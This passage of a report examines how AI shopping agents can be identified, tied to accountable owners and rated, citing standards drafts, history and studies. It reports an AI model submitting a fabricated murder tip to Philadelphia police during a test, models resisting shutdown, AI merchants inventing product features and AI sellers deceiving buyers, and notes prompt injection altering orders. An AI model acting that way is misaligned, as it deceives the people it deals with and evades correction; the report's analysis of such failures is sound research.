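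The Web Bot Auth draft has no way to revoke keys. An operator whose key is stolen can remove the key from its published list, but shops will go on accepting it until they refresh their stored copies of the list. In the draft's example, a copy may be kept for a day. Meunier and Major also tell shops not to discard a stored key just because they can't reach the operator's list, since one operator's outage would otherwise disable all its agents. This is sensible, but it could help a thief who knocks the list offline.

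A faster method is for the issuer to send a warning. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard that lets one service tell another immediately that a session or credential is no longer valid. A stricter version, meant to make different companies' systems work together, was in public review at the OpenID Foundation until late September 2026. The warnings help only shops that have set up a connection to receive them, and the workshop probably has not.

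When the customer cancels the top grant in a chain, all the grants below it should fail too. Vouched's *Why OAuth isn't enough* promotes this "cascading revocation" as one of KYA-OS's additions. To be sure that no grant has been cancelled, the workshop would have to check the status of every one when the order arrives, and a slow response from one company could delay the sale.

### Standards in late 2026

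Much of this work builds on OAuth, a standard nearly two decades old that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. In September 2026, the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings on whether the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual proposals before the group that summer.

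In the summer, the IETF approved a standard for requests that cross from one organisation to another. The agent asks its own organisation's authorization server, the computer that issues access tokens, for a short-lived grant addressed to the second organisation. The second organisation's server checks the grant and issues its own token. The second organisation can then identify who made the original request and what that person allowed. But it needs a reason to trust the first server, which is easier to arrange between two large companies than between a stranger's assistant and a two-person workshop.

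Other work was at an earlier stage. An IETF group that deals with the identity of running software adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as a working draft. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, apply existing standards to agents and define no new protocol. Others propose new protocols. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two unrelated proposals named AAuth, one of which now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) published a draft on what should happen when an agent needs an approval it doesn't yet have.

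Grace Rachmany, who heads the Decentralized Identity Foundation, suggested at an IETF session that this apparent fragmentation could also be early experimentation, according to *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

Otsuka and colleagues give two main reasons why delegation across several hops remains an unsolved problem. No widely used token format carries a whole chain of grants in a form every recipient can check, and services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. A computer can easily check that $220 is less than $250, but it is much harder to determine whether "buy kitchen equipment" at one company includes "subscribe to monthly coffee beans" at another.

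Companies also have reasons to hide parts of the chain. DeCock describes a draft in which a company removes internal details from a token before sending it to a partner. This protects information the partner shouldn't see, but the more the company removes, the more the partner has to take on trust. The chain is also hard to reconstruct afterwards. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that existing audit systems often record isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated what to whom.

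Even a complete chain would not stop a prompt injection that changed the delivery address, because the order could still be within every limit in the table. The customer could have specified the address in the top grant, but people can't foresee every detail an attacker might change.

### What a verified name leaves open

Website certificates also show how little a true name can prove. For an extra fee, certificate authorities would check that a company legally existed and put its name in the certificate, and browsers displayed that name prominently. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll lawfully obtained a certificate naming "Stripe, Inc" after registering a company of that name in Kentucky. The well-known payments company is registered in Delaware. The company and certificate cost Carroll $177 and took less than an hour. Everything in the certificate was true, and Apple's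 Safari browser showed "Stripe, Inc" in the address bar in place of the site's address. Chrome and Firefox removed company names from the address bar in 2019.

A fraudster could do the same with an agent by forming a company, buying a domain, registering the agent with ANS and signing every order. The workshop's checks would succeed, and their results would be correct. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the general objection that the identity layer now being built for agents will show who is making a request but not whether to accept it. The developers of ANS accept this and leave each application to decide what an agent may do.

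The objection is correct, but identity checks are still useful. They let the workshop turn away an operator that cheated it last month and give it a name to take to the police or a court. However, they give it no reason to accept an operator it has never met.

### Limits on the action itself

The workshop can also limit the damage from a bad order with the four safeguards that Loosemore recommends: caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo the result. These depend on what the order would do, so they work even if the agent presents no credentials.

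A cap has to cover more than one order, because forty orders at $220 each would all pass a $250 limit. The workshop might also cap the number of grinders it sells in a night before somebody looks at the orders. A receipt lets the customer see what the agent did and challenge it. To make orders easier to undo, the workshop could wait a day before sending a grinder. Honest customers would then get their grinders a day later, and the delay wouldn't work for a concert ticket or a file that the buyer downloads at once.

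Fresh confirmation works only if the question reaches a person. An agent that can read the customer's email could itself click the link in a confirmation message. DeCock notes that "human approval" often means that the agent asks its user a question locally, which the service on the other side can't verify. An early IETF draft would let the service itself demand approval. If an agent requested a $5,000 transfer, the bank would refuse and return a signed description of it. The agent could pass the description on, but any change to it would be noticed. An authorization server would then get approval from the right person and issue a token for that transfer only. The agent would try again with the token, and the bank would check that it matched the request.

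A small shop could get some of the same protection by phoning the customer about unusual orders. That becomes impractical if agents send hundreds of such orders, and limits on single actions do little to reduce the volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. Even if real taxpayers wanted every objection filed, the municipality still has to answer them.

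## Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

Caps and confirmations limit the cost of a bad order, but they don't compensate anyone, and a sender who loses nothing can try again. For compensation or deterrence, the workshop needs an **accountable principal**, meaning a person or firm that somebody can find, sue, fine or bar. This may be the customer who sent the agent or the operator that runs it. Barring requires the least from an identity system, because the workshop can block a key without knowing whose it is, while suing requires a name and an address.

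### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but there was no such witness. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

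The police had the text of the tip, the time and the case it concerned. The message asked them to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. Nothing in the message showed that software had written it, or whose software it was. A careful reader might have doubted the tip because the web page gave no description of the killer for anyone to match, but would still not have known who sent it. Web servers usually log the internet address a form comes from, and investigators can sometimes trace it. They had no reason to try because, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip went to spam and no person reviewed it.

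The police found out about the tip only because Anthropic, whose AI had sent it, told them. Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and by the police's account took another nine days to notify them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the submission in the site's records. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

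Accountability will rarely be simpler than in this case, because the developer, operator and principal were all Anthropic, a company with a known address and plenty of money. Only a link from the form to the company was missing. A signed request, such as Web Bot Auth provides, could have supplied that link in July and let the police search for anything else from the same sender. Such searches can reveal a pattern. Novaknown, citing press reports, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Without a common sender's name, these could appear to come from 20 different people who had filled in the form carelessly.

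A tip line can't require a signature from everyone, because some witnesses use it to stay anonymous. An agent that omits its signature looks just like an anonymous witness. Chan and colleagues suggest gentler forms of binding, in which a trusted intermediary holds the sender's identity and releases it only for legal action, or the agent proves only that a real person is responsible for it. Both arrangements still reduce privacy somewhat.

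### The argument for binding

The argument for tying every agent to an accountable principal starts from the claims that the agent has nothing of its own to lose, that its owner can replace its identity, and that the principal persists. If all three are true, a penalty changes conduct only when it reaches the principal.

An agent has almost nothing to lose. An agent is not a legal entity, so a court can't fine it. An agent may control a cryptocurrency wallet, but if it loses the money, the person who funded the wallet bears the loss. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but that doesn't show that the threat of shutdown would make an agent deal honestly with shops.

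How easily an agent can replace its identity depends on what a new one costs. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. This is reasonable for the identifiers they use, which anyone can generate without asking a registrar. It would be less so if new identities were expensive or if counterparties refused to deal with agents that had no history.

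The claim that the principal persists is the weakest. A person can't start again as somebody else without committing fraud, but a company's owner can close it and legally form another. The second "Stripe, Inc" showed how little this can cost. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested how easily a customer could get a company that couldn't be traced to its owner. They sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies, posing as consultants who wanted secrecy. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

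Binding an agent to a company therefore works only if somebody knows who owns the company. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many American companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. Even a register of owners can list a *straw owner*, someone who lends their name for a fee but has no control over the business. Fraudsters can keep recruiting straw owners, but they have to pay each one, and each is a real person who may talk if investigators question them.

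### Principals who are hard to reach

Some principals are easy to find but can't pay. Suppose a student with $300 runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing $30,000 in damage. A $50 safeguard would halve that chance, which saves $300 a year on average (1% of $30,000). But the student can lose no more than $300, so the safeguard saves the student only $3 a year. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyses how people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Deposits and insurance are the usual remedies. Barring the student from a shop can also work, because someone with no savings may still need to use it.

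When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, no operator checks who they are before their agent deals with a counterparty. A purchase usually leaves a payment trail, though the card may be stolen. With a tip, complaint or application, the counterparty is the first party who could ask for a name, and it may have no way of knowing that it should ask.

Even if a principal abroad is solvent and easy to identify, no workshop will hire a foreign lawyer over a $220 grinder. One solution is to require a local representative. American states require companies to name someone in the state who can receive legal papers, and European data protection law makes many foreign firms appoint a representative in the European Union. A large operator could afford this, but it would heavily burden a two-person start-up whose agents shop in 50 countries.

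Punishing a principal even for harm that nobody intended can be useful, because the threat can make a company write better instructions and read its logs sooner. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic concluded that Claude appeared to have been producing example content, with no aim of misleading anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with several other incidents, and the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it published the report. Anthropic acted without a fine or a court order, but a company that cared less about its reputation might not have.

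Some failures involve several principals, none of them obviously at fault. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Anyone could identify both sellers, and neither rule was harmful by itself. In such a case, binding agents to their principals would give a court the names, but the court would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

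### Passports and the records beneath them

Governments once had to decide whether every traveller should carry proof of identity. By the late 19th century, much of western Europe had relaxed its passport rules, and the North German Confederation had dropped its requirement in 1867. John Torpey's *The Invention of the Passport* (2000) describes how governments reversed this trend during the First World War, bringing back passport controls as emergency measures to keep spies out and men of military age in. The controls outlasted the war, and in 1920 a League of Nations conference in Paris agreed on a standard booklet.

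A passport office must first establish who the applicant is. In *The Passport in America* (2010), Craig Robertson describes how American officials long relied on an applicant's sworn statement and a witness who vouched for it. They came to prefer birth certificates, but many Americans had none. Texas, the last state to join the national birth registration system, joined in 1933. Applicants without a certificate could offer sworn statements from people who remembered the birth. A border guard who examined the passport could detect a forgery, but couldn't tell whether a witness had been mistaken or dishonest.

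The fire that followed the 1906 San Francisco earthquake destroyed the city's birth records. American law barred most Chinese immigrants at the time, and some Chinese men claimed to have been born in the city, which would make them citizens. Officials had no register to check the claim against. Some of these men later reported sons in China who didn't exist and sold those identities to unrelated young men. These "paper sons" received genuine papers that recorded a false family history.

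A sound birth record doesn't stop the rightful holder of a passport from selling it. In New York in 1914, a German ring paid sailors and other men to act much as straw owners do, applying for American passports in their own names and handing them over so that German reservists could sail home past British inspectors.

An agent's credential has the same weaknesses. In the scheme proposed by Ramil and colleagues, one layer ties each of an agent's actions to a human, so that the human can't later deny having authorised it. But the humans identify themselves through existing logins or identifiers they create themselves. If someone uses the login of an email account opened under a false name, every signature will be valid but will lead to a person who doesn't exist.

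Company records can be just as weak. Britain's company register accepted directors' names without verifying them for most of its history, and identity checks became compulsory only in November 2025. A credential showing that an operator was a registered British company could therefore have been accurate but given little evidence of who ran it. A useful credential would also record who checked the operator, against which documents and when. The workshop might accept a light check for one grinder, while a title company handling a house sale should want a much more thorough one.

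### Ways of binding

An agent can be tied to a principal through checks on its operator, a standard code for companies, proof that a unique human is behind it, or compulsory registration. They differ in whether a wronged counterparty has someone to sue and whether it can keep out a party it has barred.

| Method | Names someone to sue or fine? | Keeps a barred party out? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the operator | Yes, if the checks are sound | Only if they identify the owners |
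| Legal entity identifier | Yes, but only a firm or other organisation | No, because one owner can form many firms |
| Proof of a unique human | No | Yes, within one service |
| Compulsory registration | Yes, for those who register | Only if the registry checks the owners |

Chan and colleagues divide binding into authenticating an identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. Banks already authenticate their customers, but many online services know only a pseudonym, and no comparable system exists for dealings between agents or for other parties who might share responsibility, such as an insurer. An operator could link its identity to an agent's messages by attaching it as extra data, but people can strip that data out, and they can sometimes remove watermarks too.

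The *legal entity identifier* is a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. Regulators adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. A public database gives each holder's legal name and address, and holders report any parent company whose accounts include them. A record keeper could use the code to gather complaints about one operator across all its agents, keys and web addresses. But the database does not list the people who own a firm, so a fraudster's shell company could have a code and an accurate entry.

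*Personhood credentials* tie an agent to one human without revealing which one. In the design by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), an issuer checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential, and the site sees the same pseudonym on every visit. A shop could limit each human to five agents, and a customer it barred could not return with new ones. This would stop most Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, though people could still rent out their credentials.

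However, each website sees a different pseudonym, and the websites can't match the pseudonyms even if they cooperate. This protects users from tracking, but a bureau couldn't combine the workshop's complaint with another shop's about the same person. The workshop also couldn't learn whom to sue.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government, explains why binding is hardest among strangers. It distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The grinder order takes place in an open environment, where many of the necessary controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. The report advises organisations to work out which setting they are in, choose controls to match, decide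 whether to deploy at all, and recognise the limits of their control.

The report explicitly makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't call for compulsory binding, but it does list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on. It also sets aside cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so it doesn't cover the fraudster who forms a new company every month.

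Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the infrastructure paper with Chan and colleagues, favours compulsory registration. In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models, and Hadfield has since argued for registering agents too. The idea is based on company registration, which gives people wronged by a company a name and address they can use to sue it.

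An operator could register once and use the same number for all its agents, remaining answerable for each of them, because registering every short-lived copy of an agent would be impractical. American drone rules work this way for hobbyists, who register once and put the same number on every drone they own.

Counterparties would do much of the enforcement. Someone running a downloaded model at home could ignore the registry, but a bank or a large shop could turn away any agent without a current number. The shop would also need some way to detect agents that pass as human shoppers. The Philadelphia police can less easily refuse all anonymous senders, since some are frightened witnesses.

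## Why a shared record can make strangers deal honestly

Denying a cheat future business is easier than suing, because each shop only has to turn the cheat away. But shops that have never met the cheat can do this only if somebody tells them whom to refuse.

**Reputation** is shared information about past conduct that changes how others will deal with someone. If the workshop writes a complaint about an agent in its own notebook or sends it to a regulator, the agent's reputation stays the same until somebody else reads it. A verified identity shows which agent or operator a complaint is about, and certification covers an agent's properties, but neither is reputation, because an agent can have both before its first purchase. Trust is the counterparty's own willingness to take a risk. The workshop might trust a brand-new agent because a friend runs it, or distrust one with an excellent reputation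 because the order is for forty grinders by morning.

Reputation doesn't always encourage honesty. For example, swindlers could share an accurate list of agents that have paid inflated invoices, which would lead people to deal with those agents less honestly.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an operator's agents shop at the workshop every week and the operator earns $5 a week from these orders. Call this profit π, and let δ be what a dollar next week is worth to the operator today. δ is less than 1 because people prefer to have money sooner and because the dealings might end for some other reason. If the operator stays honest, its profits are worth

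π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

Cheating yields a gain g once, and then the workshop refuses all further orders. Honesty therefore pays when

π/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With π = 5 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 50, so an operator has a reason to cheat on any single deal where cheating would gain it more than $50. An operator that ordered a grinder, falsely disputed the charge and kept the grinder would gain $220. The workshop's business alone is worth too little to prevent this.

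A shared record raises the cost of cheating. If five such shops read one another's complaints and all refuse a known cheat, the operator risks losing $25 a week, worth $250 in total, which is more than it would gain from the false dispute. But the shops must share complaints quickly, because an operator that cheats all five in the same week, before any has read the others' complaints, gains $1,100.

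Reputation does least to keep somebody honest when they are about to leave. With δ = 0.5, the workshop's business is worth only $10 to the operator. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site.

A shared record also deters fraud less when victims stay silent. Suppose only one fraud in ten becomes known. An operator that cheats the workshop gives up the $5 it would have earned honestly this week and takes a one-in-ten chance of losing later profits worth $45. Its expected loss is $9.50, so any fraud worth more than that is tempting.

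### Traders who never meet twice

Merchants at medieval fairs often dealt with people they would never see again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges could have kept these merchants honest under a commercial code called the *law merchant*. The judges had little power over a merchant who had gone home.

In the model, each trader meets a new partner every period and never meets the same one twice. An honest deal earns each side 1, and cheating an honest partner earns more. If nobody can learn how a partner has behaved before, everyone cheats. If everyone knew, honesty could survive without any judges, because a cheat's next partner would punish the cheat even though somebody else was the victim. Keeping every trader fully informed would be expensive, so the judge supplies only part of this knowledge:

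1. Before a deal, each trader may pay the judge a fee to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two then trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim may pay to bring a complaint, but only after having consulted the judge before the deal.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation. Nobody can force the cheat to pay.
5. The judge records any unpaid compensation, and traders who ask about the cheat later refuse to deal.

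In the most extreme example Milgrom and colleagues give, cheating earns 7, consulting the judge costs one-third, complaining costs 3, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. With δ = 0.9, the system only just works. A cheat gains 6 more than an honest trader but must pay all 6 in compensation. The victim receives 3, which covers the cost of complaining. The cheat is willing to pay because the right to go on trading is also worth 6. Each later honest deal is worth two-thirds after the judge's fee, which gives a total of ⅔ × 0.9/0.1 = 6.

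A trader who checks a partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone else but pays the whole cost of checking. In the model, only traders who have checked can complain, which gives them a reason to check. Victims also have little reason to spend more money complaining about a deal that has already gone wrong unless they can receive compensation.

Judges may also be dishonest. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to damage an honest trader's record unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders can defeat this threat by refusing to pay and taking their business away for that period. It appears harder to stop a judge from hiding a real judgment in return for a bribe, since both the judge and the cheat gain from this.

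Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, by Edwards and Ogilvie, finds that public institutions, rather than a private system, enforced contracts at the most famous of the fairs. The model shows that a record and a boycott could be enough under certain conditions, but the fairs are poor evidence that they ever were. An argument from the fairs that agents can do without courts therefore rests only on the model's mathematics.

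### Keeping, consulting and reporting

The model works only if someone keeps the record, traders consult it and victims report to it. Software makes all three easier. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a shared record in which AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). When the researchers tested its search function, Cairn held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources.

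Storing the ratings is easy, as long as each entry names the operator as well as the model. Checking them can take almost no effort too. Anyone can read Cairn's scores without an account, and a shop's software could look up every order automatically. But responding too strictly to bad scores can keep the record from gathering new evidence. Chard and colleagues simulated a group of agents in which some always gave wrong answers, and measured how well the scores identified those agents. Their measure, F1, equals 1 when the scores identify all of those agents and no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused every partner below a fixed score, because the refused agents received no further ratings.

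A liar with one bad rating looks the same as an honest agent that failed once. The medieval judge avoided this problem by investigating each complaint, so a single verdict was enough to tell them apart. A bureau that only collects ratings would need some shops to keep accepting small orders from doubtful agents to produce more ratings, and those shops would bear the losses.

The hardest part of keeping a shared record has been getting people to report their experiences. According to Chard and colleagues, earlier rating systems for web services never got beyond prototypes because too few people supplied ratings. Cairn's add-on for the coding agent Claude Code sends each tool call and part of its result to a small AI model, which writes a rating. This adds very little to the cost of the call.

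Automatic ratings work well for failures that are immediately visible, such as a tool returning an error. A disputed charge may not come to light until weeks after the sale, so the workshop's payment software would have to file the report. Reports that cost little to file are also easy to invent, whereas the medieval complainant's fee paid for an investigation.

Even sincere ratings can measure the wrong thing. Chard and colleagues had an AI model grade comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The grades had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents received (r = 0.03), so a record keeper that relied on upvotes would be measuring popularity.

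### Tappan's ledgers

American wholesalers in the 1830s had much the same problem as the workshop. Storekeepers came to New York each spring and fall to buy goods on credit, and the wholesalers had to guess whether these strangers would pay. Many storekeepers brought letters of recommendation from a clergyman, lawyer or banker. *The Good Consumer* (Lauer, 2008) notes that a persistent or well-connected applicant could easily get one.

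Lewis Tappan, a silk wholesaler and prominent abolitionist, lost heavily by trusting such letters. The financial panic of 1837 nearly bankrupted his firm. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency, which sold wholesalers reports on storekeepers all over the country. The reports came from local correspondents, who were mostly lawyers and included Abraham Lincoln. They received no pay, but the agency gave them debt-collection work. It had more than 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s.

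Clerks copied the reports into huge ledgers, arranged by state and county. Subscribers had to visit the office, where a clerk behind a screened counter read the entry aloud. They could take away only their own notes. The entries covered both finances and character. One from 1852 described Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, as a "hard scrubbing", industrious and prudent man who owned property and had no debts. In the late 1850s, printed reference books began to reduce such remarks to codes.

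The Mercantile Agency let a storekeeper with a good reputation at home get credit from a wholesaler who had never heard of him. It had nearly 2,000 subscribers by 1851 and offices in 18 American cities by 1861, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*. An account from 1857 describes a wholesaler with a private telegraph line to one such agency. While one partner showed a customer silks, the other could learn that the customer owned a farm worth $8,000 and had failed in business once, five years earlier.

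Bunk's *Rate the Room* quotes an early advertisement in which Tappan offered merchants a free test. They could bring a list of their recent bad debts and see what the agency's books contained about each debtor at the time of the sale. This was a good way to count missed warnings, but it couldn't reveal false alarms because the list left out every customer who had paid.

The reports were often wrong or hard to use. Hutchins failed several times and went out of business in 1860. Alfred Herrenschmidt, the son of a rich French leather dealer, received a glowing report in 1852, but two years later the agency heard he had fled to Strasbourg. A correspondent wrote that Charles Dull, a Philadelphia paper dealer, had a poor reputation as a man but would no doubt pay his debts. A wholesaler who read only "poor reputation" would have turned away a good customer.

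Some errors came from the correspondents. Lauer cites complaints that they were inexperienced or held grudges, and that storekeepers in towns with two factions expected unfair reports from the other side. History News Network's *Where Did Credit Reporting Come From*, which summarises an interview with Lauer, adds that correspondents judged people partly by race and gender. Merchants who lost credit because of bad reports sometimes sued for libel.

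Reports also went out of date. A 1900 survey by an association of credit managers found that nearly 60% of reports from Tappan's successor, R.G. Dun, and its rival Bradstreet either lacked a financial statement or contained information more than a year old. *The Evolution of Commercial Credit Reporting Agencies in Nineteenth-Century America* (Madison, 1974) notes that two historians who used the old reports, including Madison, found them generally reliable despite the gaps.

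Tappan's agency is a closer precedent for "know your agent" than the star ratings on a shopping site, because sellers used it to check buyers. But it recorded opinions about storekeepers without a judge or a hearing, and storekeepers couldn't clear their names by paying compensation. Its commercial success shows that wholesalers valued the warnings, but it is weaker evidence that being watched made storekeepers more honest.

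### How much ratings move buyers

Experiments can separate the effect of a reputation from the quality of the goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under new seller names that he also controlled. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

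If the same percentage applied to coffee grinders, a good name would add about $18 to a $220 sale. With δ = 0.9 and one sale per period, that premium is worth about $178 over time. A seller could gain $220 by taking the money and shipping nothing, so the premium alone would not keep that seller honest. This shortfall matters most when a seller can restart under a new name, because the premium may then be nearly all the seller has to lose.

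Bad ratings had less effect than good ones. In a second experiment, described in an earlier version of the paper by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003), one or two negative ratings did not lower the prices that new sellers received. Buyers may already have been so wary of new sellers that a complaint made little difference, in which case a newcomer risks little by cheating early.

AI buyers can respond strongly to ratings. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of their mock shop's page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then estimated the effect of each one separately. The table starts with a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time.

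| AI buyer | Chosen after a 0.1-star higher rating | Chosen after an "Overall Pick" label | Price rise that doubling the reviews would offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 24.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 19.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | 42.6% | 17% |

Raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star was enough to double its sales to GPT-4.1. Yet when one product was rated 0.1 higher and was otherwise identical to the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose another product 28.7% of the time. Position on the page also had a large effect. For both models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price.

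The value of a good record also depends on the customer's instructions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how AI models choose between sellers on Amazon and found that they weighed ratings, reviews, price and delivery very differently. GPT-4.1-Nano tended to favour high ratings without guidance, but when told to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

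Ratings take many sales to earn, but they compete with claims that a seller can type in a minute. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a one-sentence cue, such as a "best-seller" claim, as an equivalent change in price, so that researchers can compare how strongly different cues sway an AI shopper. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI buyers a choice between two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing had a single invented feature, the most sceptical buyer chose it 80% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A dishonest seller could use such claims to win back some of the sales it lost because of a poor rating.

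### Whether a bad rating changes an agent's conduct

The honesty condition assumes that whoever might cheat notices the lost business and responds to it, which AI agents don't always do. Yang and colleagues also had AI merchants write product listings in a simulated market. Each merchant saw some of a product's real features and could add others, true or false. The platform received only complaints, with no record of which claims were true. It lowered a merchant's rating and sales when complaints exceeded the level that honest sellers would receive by mistake.

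Telling the merchants to be honest did little good. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were made up. The penalty alone cost them sales but barely changed this. Yang and colleagues then had the software add a short note whenever a merchant's rating fell. The note didn't mention honesty, but suggested that the merchant reconsider whatever might have reduced its reputation and sales. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated the most and by 17 and 34 points in the other two, compared with merchants that received a neutral note and no penalty.

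All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make the connection without help. But the result adds to the case for penalising the operator, who can see that sales have fallen and change the agent's instructions. An operator who never looks at the agent's rating may keep losing business without the agent becoming any more honest.

Lei and colleagues tested a different incentive in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and past ratings. With ratings alone, sellers learned to exploit the system. They deceived buyers less when they could stake money on a claim, losing the money if a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false.

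A stake directly reduces the gain from cheating, so it can deter an operator that has no interest in future business. If the operator in the grinder example had to deposit $220 and would lose it for making a false dispute, it would gain nothing from making one, even in its last week of trading. Somebody would still have to establish that the dispute was false.

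## What the record holds and how it becomes a score

A ruling on one false dispute would be a single entry in an agent's file. The file could also record ordinary sales, failed orders, test results and changes to the agent's model or owner. The workshop can't read all of this during checkout, so a record keeper has to condense it, and the method it chooses affects which agents look safe.

### Kinds of entry

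| Entry | Who could furnish it | How to check it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed order | Shop or payment company | Match it to a signed order and a payment | Configuration and operator |
| Failed order | Shop or operator | Compare both sides' logs | Configuration, sometimes the model |
| Dispute | Bank or shop | Look up the ruling | Operator or customer |
| Incident | Victim, operator or developer | Investigate the logs | Any layer, depending on the cause |
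| Test result | Independent tester | Repeat the test | Model version and configuration |
| Certificate | Certifier | Check the signature and expiry date | Whatever the certifier examined |
| Change of model | Operator | Sample the agent's answers or inspect the hardware | Model |
| Change of owner | Operator | Search company registers | Operator |

The record needs to include completed orders, because a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one has made 120 sales and the other 150. Both have 99% positive feedback, though 20 of the first seller's buyers left no rating and 50 of the second's did not. A missing rating is a bad sign, because buyers are less willing to leave one after a bad experience (Hui, Klein and Stahl, *Learning from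 Online Ratings*, 2024). A payment company could supply the number of orders without asking anyone for an opinion.

A dispute is only an accusation until somebody rules on it, so its entry should include the outcome. If a customer falsely claims that an order never arrived, the entry should count against the customer, not the agent. Test results need the model's version number, because the model may have changed since the test.

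*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a standard form for entries. Each entry records the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check and the time. A last field holds later disputes, reversals and penalties, so a chargeback six weeks after the sale would correct an order first entered as a success. A check's strength is how informative it is and how hard it is to fool. Chishti and colleagues rank an expert's adversarial review above an automated test, but they leave open how to measure the difference.

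### Which incidents to link to an agent

Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID could link to incidents at six levels:

- this session;
- all sessions with some common property, such as harmful instructions in the system prompt;
- this user;
- dealings between a system and a particular party or type of party, such as hospitals;
- one version of the system;
- several versions of the system.

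The workshop would usually find an empty page at the link to this session. It would learn more from how the assistant has treated other small shops. The list has no level covering all of an operator's products, which the workshop would need to avoid an operator with a bad history. Every level also needs its own count of dealings, because forty incidents are alarming in a thousand sessions but not in a billion.

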